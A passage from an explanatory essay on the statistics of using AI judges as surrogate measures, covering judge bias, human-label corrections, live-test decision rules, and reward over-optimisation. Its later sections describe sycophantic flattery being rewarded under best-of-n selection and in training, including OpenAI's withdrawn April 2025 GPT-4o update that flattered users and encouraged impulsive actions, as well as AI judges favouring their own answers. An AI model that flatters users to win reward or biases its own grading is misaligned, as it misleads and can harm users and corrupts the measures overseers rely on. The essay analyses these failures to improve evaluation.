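A real improvement of 2 points has become an apparent loss of a quarter of a point. Using 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, the general formula is

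apparent effect = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) × true effect + (Se₁ − Se₀) × p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀) × (1 − p₁).

Here that is 0.85 × 2.0 − 3 × 0.65 = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25. With these figures, a three-point loss of sensitivity would hide any true gain smaller than about 2.3 points.

More test prompts don't help, because they reduce only random error. With 1,000 separate prompts for each version, the difference in pass rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the developer would see no clear effect. With a million prompts, the standard error is 0.07 points, and the developer would be confident that the new version is worse.

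An ordinary validation study would barely reveal the problem. The judge would look excellent because it agrees with people on 92 per cent of the old version's answers and 90 per cent of the new version's. Even a developer who knew that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differed by no more than three points between versions could conclude only that the true effect was between a loss of 3.8 points and a gain of 3.2.

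### Why high agreement doesn't prevent false findings

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with no true difference but a biased AI judge. A test at the usual threshold should report a difference in 5 per cent of such comparisons. For rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5 per cent only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but in one set of simulations the false-finding rate was still about 37 per cent at a kappa of 0.81. These rates depend on the biases that Arawjo built into the simulations, so they don't show how often published findings are false.

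A judge that agrees more closely with people can lead to false conclusions more often. Suppose a judge reproduces every human rating exactly, except that it adds 0.4 points to every answer from the new version. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and the two versions are equally good, the judge's ratings will have a 0.98 correlation with the human ratings. But with 200 answers from each version, the false difference of 0.4 points is four standard errors, so the new version would appear significantly better in about 98 per cent of such comparisons. A less consistent judge with the same bias would agree less with people, but its random errors would sometimes hide the false difference.

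Arawjo concludes that researchers should never run a statistical test on an AI judge's raw scores alone, however closely they agree with human ratings. Testing raw scores alone is common in published work.

### Self-preference and other biases

An AI model used as a judge may rank its own answers higher than other judges do. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this in an experiment where AI models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions closer to the top than the other judges placed it. Every judge favored its own answers, including the judges whose answers were among the weakest.

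An AI judge that gives its own answers high scores may simply write good answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that without some measure of actual quality, such as human scores, researchers can mistake deserved high scores for bias. A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how often the judge prefers an equally poor answer from another model of similar ability, and counting only the excess over that rate as self-preference.

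*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested judges on material without a writing style. Ten models scored sets of story constraints that had been selected from a shared list, some by the judge itself and some by other models. Self-preference disappeared when the sets had no labels showing which model had chosen them. A set's score rose when the researchers labelled it as the judge's own choice and fell when they labelled it as another model's, whether or not the label was true. This suggests that much of the self-preference in other experiments may come from style or from clues about authorship.

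For a developer comparing two versions, whether the judge's bias is the same for both matters more than its cause. If the new version uses the same underlying model as the judge and the old one doesn't, the judge's accuracy may well differ between them. Using a different model as the judge may not prevent this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges preferred answers from models in their own family. Schultzberg notes that replacing the underlying model could introduce this kind of error even if small changes to the instructions don't.

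A change of instructions can still bias the scores if it affects the length of the answers. In one of Arawjo's constructed examples, a student adds rules for plain writing to a system that comments on practice interviews. The rules make the comments shorter, and the judge tends to score longer comments higher. It rates the plain comments 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the student sees no clear difference even though the rules may have improved the comments.

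*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four AI judges and found that all but one, Skywork, favoured longer answers. It also warns that such differences may not show up in the judges' accuracy against human preferences.

### Correcting the verdicts with human labels

If people label some of the answers, a developer can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

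estimated share of good answers = (judge's pass rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, the old version's share is (0.5855 − 0.05)/0.85, or 63 per cent, and the new version's is (0.583 − 0.05)/0.82, or 65 per cent. This recovers the true gain only because the calculation uses each version's own sensitivity. A developer who had labelled only the old version's answers would use 0.85 for both and still find a small loss.

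People would also have to label about 2,000 good answers from each version to estimate the three-point difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one point.

Lee and colleagues calculate how many labels a single system needs. In their main example, the judge passes 90 per cent of good answers but fails only 70 per cent of bad ones. Its pass rate overstates the share of good answers when that share is below 75 per cent, and understates it when the share is higher. When the judge passes 30 per cent of all answers, they find that about 200 labels give a 95 per cent confidence interval less than 10 points wide. But this case is unusually easy, because the corrected estimate is zero and the formula cuts off the part of the interval below zero.

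If the same judge passes 60 per cent of answers, the corrected estimate is 50 per cent. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, an interval 10 points wide then takes about 640 human labels, split evenly between good and bad answers. Without any judge, a random sample of about 384 human labels would give an interval of that width, so using this judge would increase the human work. They also identify the combinations of accuracy and error rates for which their method is more precise than human labels alone.

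### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan use the labels to estimate how good answers with a given score are, rather than how often the judge passes good answers. This applies the idea behind the surrogate index to AI systems. They collect S and T for some of one system's answers and fit a curve f(S, X) that predicts T from the score S and features X of the answer, such as its length. They then apply the curve to another system's scores.

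The prediction for the new system is correct on average if

average of [T − f(S, X)] among the new system's answers = 0.

The residual is the difference T − f(S, X). The average residual is exactly the error in the new system's predicted average, so a developer can estimate that error by labelling some of the system's answers. Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 labels for each system. If the average residual is clearly different from zero, they advise fitting a new curve for that system or not reporting its score.

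This condition is weaker than the fourth criterion, because answers with the same score may still differ in quality between systems as long as the differences cancel out. It is also easier to check than the assumptions of the surrogate index, because the new trial had no outcomes to check those against. But it ensures only that the average is correct, so a curve could overrate a system's medical answers, underrate its legal ones and still pass.

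The method was tested on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous AI models. Five systems answered every prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI.

The curve came from the first system. The test found no significant average residual for the copy, the larger model, or the system with different instructions. For the deliberately unhelpful system, the average residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the curve's estimates were much too high. Landesberg and Narayan say that this system still ranked last without any correction, and they give its corrected score as about 0.48, against roughly 0.75 for the others. These statements conflict, because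 adding back the 0.31 would give an uncorrected score of 0.79, which would rank first. The 0.48 is more likely the uncorrected score.

Calibration improved the ranking only a little. Averaged over all the settings tested, raw scores ranked 91 per cent of pairs of systems correctly, and calibrated scores 94 per cent. Four of the ten possible pairs included the unhelpful system. Calibration improved the estimates themselves much more. In 50 repetitions, confidence intervals based on raw scores never contained the true value, whereas intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

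A system written to be unhelpful is also easy to detect. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 and people label 100 answers. The average residual then has a standard error of 0.02, so a shift of 0.31 is more than fifteen standard errors. A shift would need to be about 0.056 to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected, and many improvements developers want to measure are smaller than that. As with Prentice's fourth criterion, a surrogate may pass the test only because the sample was small.

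In a separate experiment with programming tasks, GPT-4o mini failed more subtly as a judge of its own code. The average residual was −0.065, which was statistically significant. Landesberg and Narayan advise against using a model to judge itself without this check.

### Reference labels from another model

In the main benchmark, the reference scores used as T all came from GPT-5, a larger OpenAI model, rather than from people. The experiment shows that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's scores, and that the residual test can detect when they don't. It didn't test whether either model's scores predict what people think of an answer or whether it helps them. If both models score long answers too highly, the residuals could average zero even though people prefer the short ones.

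Landesberg and Narayan say that the labels would normally come from human raters or measured outcomes, and they treat the choice of reference as outside the scope of their method.

They also compared their method with the correction used by Lee and colleagues on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena with recorded preferences. Both methods produced intervals that contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, but their own intervals were one-ninth as wide. Lee and colleagues' correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was only about 0.41 for this weak judge, so it magnified every error. It also reduces each score to a yes or no.

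However, the older formula did better when the labelled sample was unlike the answers being evaluated. Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of wins in the labelled sample while keeping it at about 51 per cent in the test data. Their own estimates were too low by 0.14 when the labelled sample had 30 per cent wins, and too high by 0.14 when it had 70 per cent. The older formula's average error stayed below 0.007. That formula assumes that f(S | T) stays the same, which was true in this experiment. The curve assumes that f(T | S) stays the same, but this changes with the share of good answers even if the judge is equally accurate, as in the example of the 63 and 65 per cent shares.

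### How many human ratings a study needs

Another approach keeps human ratings in the final estimate instead of using them only to check the judge. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design in which a model rates all N answers and people rate a random sample of n. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average model rating of all N answers + average of (human rating − model rating) in the sample of n.

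Suppose the model's average rating is 7.4, and people rate a random sample of the answers 0.6 points lower on average than the model does. The estimate is then 6.8. Because the sample is random, the estimate is right on average even if the model is a bad judge, though it is less precise.

To plan a study, the investigator first works out how many ratings it would need if people rated everything. Kim calls this number n*. If R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and those predicted from the model, rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

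n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)].

The table shows the number of human ratings needed to match a study with 200.

| R² | 400 model ratings | 2,000 model ratings | Unlimited model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

In Kim's example, with an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 model ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. However many answers the model rates, the number of human ratings needed can't fall below 1 − R² times the number needed without the model. The highest correlation for any judge in Han and colleagues' study was 0.88, or an R² of 0.77, so that judge could replace at most about 77 per cent of the human ratings.

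The investigator has to guess R² from a pilot study. If it turns out to be 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 65 human ratings, combined with the AI scores, give the precision of about 126 human ratings instead of 200. The study's estimate is still unbiased but less precise than planned.

When an AI judge is better at some kinds of question than others, people can rate more of the answers it scores less accurately. Kim gives an example with 500 answers for which R² is 0.8 and 500 for which it is 0.3. To match 200 human ratings, the best plan has people rate 33 answers from the first group and 61 from the second, a total of 94, compared with about 101 if both groups are sampled at the same rate. This reduction is modest, and it never exceeded about 13 per cent in the cases Kim examined.

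Arawjo uses prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, and adapts it to nine common statistical tests. The method combines the ratings in a similar way, and its formula for the effective number of human ratings is algebraically the same as Kim's. With an R² of at least 0.4, a set of human ratings is as informative as one about one and a half times as large. Arawjo suggests not using the judge if R² is below 0.2. He also suggests that people rate at least 30 answers from each version being compared, and never fewer than 15.

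The sample of answers that humans rate has to be random, and the developer must not use it to improve the judge. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions to remove its disagreements with the human raters, the judge will look more accurate on those answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo also wants researchers to report the judge's exact version and instructions, how they chose the answers for human rating, and the effective sample size.

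*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search results. People label individual documents as relevant or not, but the measure of interest, such as the share of relevant documents among the first ten, applies to a whole query. The paper tests the adapted method on a public benchmark and on an experiment with a working product.

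Because people rate answers from both versions, these designs also correct for a judge that is less accurate on one of them. In the earlier example, the judge's scores show a loss of 0.25 points, and the human ratings would on average add 2.25, giving a gain of 2 points. That difference is small, so detecting it with human ratings alone would take about 9,000 answers from each version, by the sample size formula used for clinical trials. The judge's R² is about 0.69 for the old version and 0.63 for the new one, so even with unlimited model ratings, people would still have to rate about 3,000 answers from each.

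## Whether gains in model-graded scores become gains for people

A developer who corrects an AI judge with human ratings learns whether people prefer the new version's answers, but not whether it solves more customers' problems. Companies usually find that out with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version. This is a randomised trial with customers in place of patients. It takes time, and some users may get a worse product while it runs, so a company would like to skip it when the scores have improved enough.

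### When a company could skip the live test

Schultzberg proposes a rule for deciding this. The company first collects past changes for which it measured both the effect on the score (S) and the effect on the outcome (T). After correcting for sampling error, it estimates how the two effects are related. For any new gain in the score, it can then calculate the probability that the change doesn't improve the outcome. With a limit of 10 per cent, the company

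- releases the change if the probability of no benefit is at most 10 per cent,
- rejects it if the probability of a benefit is at most 10 per cent, and
- runs a live test in every other case.

In Schultzberg's example, an AI system answers customers' questions and T is the share of problems it solves. Past changes raised T by an average of 0.05 percentage points and the score by 0.5 points, and trial-level R² is 0.6. Each extra point of measured gain in the score raises the predicted effect on T by 0.093 percentage points. Actual effects vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. The predicted effect must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points, for the probability of no benefit to be 10 per cent. That requires a measured gain of 2.94 points in the score, since 0.05 + 0.093 × (2.94 − 0.5) = 0.277.

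This threshold is a version of the surrogate threshold effect. About 14 per cent of changes would reach it, and another 6 per cent would lower the score enough for the company to reject them. The other 80 per cent would still need a live test, so the company would avoid only one test in five, even with a fairly strong relation between S and T.

The company also has to estimate the relation from a limited record. In simulations with 100 past changes and a limit of 5 per cent, an average of 3.3 per cent of released changes did harm, but the rate was above 5 per cent for a fifth of the simulated records. When one change in five came, unknown to the company, from a group in which S and T were only weakly related, 26 per cent of released changes did harm, although the limit was 10 per cent. The company could not have detected this problem from the estimate of R² for the whole record, which was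 nearly correct.

### Headlines at Upworthy

Schultzberg tried the rule on public data from Upworthy, an American website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After he excluded tests with faulty randomisation or too few views, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each headline five times from 0 to 100. T was the share of readers who clicked.

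The corrected R² was 0.023, so effects on the ratings barely predicted effects on clicks. Sampling error doesn't explain this, because it would have lowered the true R² by only about a third. The rule required a headline to gain 134 points to be released without a live test, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. It therefore sent all 183 changes to a live test, as it should when the score is uninformative.

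The result is weak evidence against AI judges in general, because the judge was told to rate headlines on clarity, not on how many clicks they would attract. A clear headline was one that told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to force a click. Holding back the point may well attract more clicks. Schultzberg notes that a judge asked about engagement might do better. It is also debatable whether clarity or clicks is closer to a benefit for readers, since someone can click on a teasing headline and be disappointed by the article.

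Some companies sell AI judges meant to predict which of two web page designs will win a live test. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) explains how such a product can look accurate without being useful. In published collections of tests, the new design usually won, so a judge that always picks it is right about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. The paper's own judge mostly failed in tests with hypotheses fixed in advance. One way of using it looked promising, but a check on new data was inconclusive.

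### How a company can miss a later failure

Suppose the rule works at first, and the company starts releasing changes based on scores alone, without measuring T for them. If large score gains later stop helping customers, the results of the remaining live tests may stay the same, because those tests cover only changes with moderate scores.

Schultzberg simulated this with 150 proposed changes per period. From the seventh period on, raising the score beyond a certain point made the outcome worse. The company kept releasing about 19 changes per period, and about six of them did harm. Monitoring the remaining live tests revealed the problem in only 1.7 per cent of runs. When the company also ran live tests on a random 40 per cent of the changes it would otherwise have released on scores alone, it found the problem in 96 per cent of runs, typically three or four periods after it began.

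These audits serve the same purpose as confirmatory trials after accelerated approval. They also reduce the savings that made the score attractive, because two in five of the skipped tests have to take place after all.

### Customer support at Nubank

The best evidence that gains in scores can become gains for customers comes from Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps customers whose bank card hasn't arrived. AI judges checked its conversations for five kinds of failure, such as not looking up the delivery data. The bank measured satisfaction by asking customers right after a conversation how likely they were to recommend the service.

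Gupta and colleagues compared ten new versions of a customer service system with the original in live tests. Customers were more satisfied with versions that failed less often. The best versions reduced the failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by 37 points, while one that barely changed the failure rate had little effect on satisfaction. Customers also solved more problems without a human agent, so the higher ratings didn't come just from handing difficult cases to people.

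On single conversations, four of the judges agreed with the bank's analysts in only 73 to 89 per cent of test cases. Their scores are another example of a surrogate that is often wrong about individual cases, even though effects measured on it can be informative.

Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't give a coefficient, and eleven versions of one system are limited evidence. The first version could only look up help articles and transfer customers to a human. Later versions gradually added delivery tracking and card replacement, which would improve almost any measure of quality. When each version builds on the last, S and T can rise together even if the scores can't show which of two similar versions is better. The bank also used the scores to drop unpromising versions, so the live tests provide little evidence of whether customers would have liked any of those.

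A comparison of two versions, one built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the other on GPT-5, is closer to the decision a developer usually faces. The GPT-5 version had fewer failures on every measure except conciseness and also did better with customers, but this is only one pair of versions.

The relation between S and T also differed greatly between the bank's systems.

| System | Change in failure rate (points) | Change in satisfaction (points) |
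|---|---|---|
| Card delivery, best versions | −20 to −25 | +37 |
| Overdue debt | −3.5 | +40 |
| Credit limits | −15 for missing account details, −11 for lack of empathy | +4.5 |

For card delivery, satisfaction rose by roughly 1.6 points for each point the failure rate fell. Applying that ratio to the debt system would have predicted a gain of about 6 points instead of the actual 40. For credit limits, it would have predicted a gain several times too large. The judges checked for different failures in each system, so there was little reason to expect the same ratio. In all three cases, satisfaction rose as failures fell, so the scores were a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

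The choice of what to score also mattered in a study of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, had an AI judge rate 60 sales conversations by human staff on seven qualities. Scores for drawing out the customer's needs correlated at 0.37 with whether the customer paid, but scores for remembering earlier details correlated at only 0.02. Averaging all seven diluted the useful scores, so the overall score correlated at 0.27.

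In a pilot study of 14 conversations, higher scores were associated with fewer sales. The pilot mixed AI conversations, none of which led to a sale, with human ones chosen mainly from completed sales, so the negative association was largely due to confounding. The larger study avoids that problem but shows only an individual-level association, so remembering more details won't necessarily change how much a salesperson sells.

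### Medical advice with and without people

People can also fail to turn a model's excellent answers into good decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

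When the models received the full description themselves, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

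Part of the loss occurred during the conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The remaining loss came afterwards, because many participants left the relevant condition out of their answer even though the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

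Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. The margins of error, about 6 points either way, are too wide to establish that the order changed. Still, a developer couldn't have relied on the solo scores to choose the model that would help people most.

Bean and colleagues also tested two substitutes for human participants. The first was the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions, which were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded. The second was an AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, their results varied less, and they predicted the human results only weakly.

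The participants responded to written scenarios, so the study doesn't show what happens to people who are actually ill. The three models are also old now. A newer model might do better by asking more questions, but better medical knowledge alone wouldn't be enough, since these models could already name a relevant condition nearly every time.

### Choosing the highest score

So far we have assumed that developers use the score only to evaluate a finished version of a model. A high score means something different when they train the model on the score or use it to pick the best of many answers.

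Suppose that each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error:

S = T + error.

Suppose also that T and the error are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of S is then √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 100 scores is about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5.

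That answer probably has a high score partly because it is good and partly because its error happens to be large. The expected quality of an answer with a given score is

average of T given S = S × variance of T / (variance of T + variance of error).

If quality and error have equal variances, each makes up half of the score, so the chosen answer's quality is about 1.8, even though its score is 3.5.

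The real gain is smaller than the gain in score, but choosing from more candidates still helps, because an answer with a score of 4 is on average better than one with a score of 3. A developer who knows the two variances can also correct for the exaggeration by halving the score.

The gain reverses only if the highest-scoring answers are worse. Suppose one answer in 1,000 flatters the user in a way that adds 10 points to its score but makes the answer itself 3 points worse, while the other answers stay the same.

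| Candidates to choose from | Best score, no flattery | Its true quality | Best score, rare flattery | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | −0.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.1 | −1.9 |

Flattering answers hardly matter among ten candidates because there usually aren't any, but a set of 1,000 usually contains at least one, and it almost always gets chosen. The user would then be better off with an answer picked at random.

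Validating the score beforehand might not reveal this. Across all answers, the flattering ones reduce the correlation between S and T only from 0.71 to 0.67. If people checked 500 random answers, there would be a 61 per cent chance that none of them was flattering.

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many answers, the scores of the chosen answers fall in a range where there was little or no data to validate the judge. Training goes further, because it changes how often each kind of answer occurs. A model that gets higher scores for flattery will produce more of it, so a kind of answer that was one in 1,000 during validation may become typical. This violates the surrogate index's comparability assumption, because the relation between S and T in the old answers no longer holds in the new ones.

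### Experiments on over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised answers against a small model's score (S) and checked the large model's score (T).

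They either chose the highest-scoring of n answers or trained the answering model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new answers have moved from the original model's. T followed these formulas, where α and β depend on the small reward model:

choosing the best of n: T = d(α − βd)

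reinforcement learning: T = d(α − β log d).

Both curves rise and then fall. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing the best of n answers improves T until d reaches 2, when n is about 150. Beyond that, S keeps rising while T falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, because such error shrinks a gain but never reverses it. Either the errors had a different distribution, or optimisation had changed the relation between the two scores.

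Training methods that don't use a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as T.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in T is at most about

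σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K reaches log(pM), moving further from the original model can't raise this limit. Collecting more comparisons raises it slowly, by only 41 per cent if pM grows from 1,000 to a million.

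They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results. The formula describes a gain that levels off, so it can help a developer decide when to stop training. It doesn't predict how much damage further training would do. Aouad and colleagues also cite work from 2023 to 2025 that reduced over-optimisation by combining several reward models or by treating uncertain scores more cautiously.

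All these experiments used another model's verdict as T. They show that optimising one model's score can eventually lower another's, but they don't show whether or when people would notice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw a model that did well on its surrogates. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began restoring the previous version. The update was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

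One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a thumbs-up is an imperfect surrogate for a helpful answer. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

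The update had passed OpenAI's automated evaluations, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. It had also passed a live test, in which a small number of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

A live test didn't prevent the mistake, because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and product use. These are real human responses, but they are still surrogates if the true endpoint is whether the advice was good for the person. Training had also rewarded one of these measures, so a good result on it was weak evidence of anything else.

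OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment made within days. The company had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately. It didn't publish an experiment showing how much each contributed, and it didn't measure how many people the update harmed. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the metrics looked good.

### Selection in drug development

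Drug companies also select on surrogates when they test several compounds or doses and continue with those that shrink tumours or lower cholesterol the most. The winner's early results will usually be exaggerated. If ten drugs have the same mix of real differences and chance as the answers in the table above, the best one will appear to have an effect of 2.2 when its real effect is 1.1.

A new trial largely corrects this kind of error, because the patients are different and the same drug is unlikely to benefit from chance again. Running an AI judge again on the same answers doesn't help in the same way, because if the judge scores flattery too highly, it will do so every time.

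When a drug improves the surrogate without helping patients, a new trial that measures only the surrogate won't correct the error. Choosing drugs by bone density alone would have favoured sodium fluoride, which made bone denser but more brittle. Choosing answers by model-graded score favours flattery for the same reason. Encainide and flecainide had likewise been chosen for how well they suppressed extra heartbeats.

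Drug development usually optimizes a surrogate less heavily than AI training does. A company takes only a few candidates into large trials, and it can't adjust a molecule after every patient's blood test. A developer can adjust a model thousands of times during training in response to the same score, so even a rare fault in the score has many chances to affect the model. Drug trials also record deaths and side effects even when the main endpoint is a surrogate, and investigators discovered the extra deaths on venetoclax this way.

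It is hard to know how many surrogate failures in medicine are due to selection. Companies seldom measure T for drugs that did poorly on S, so nobody can compare the drugs they chose with the ones they abandoned.
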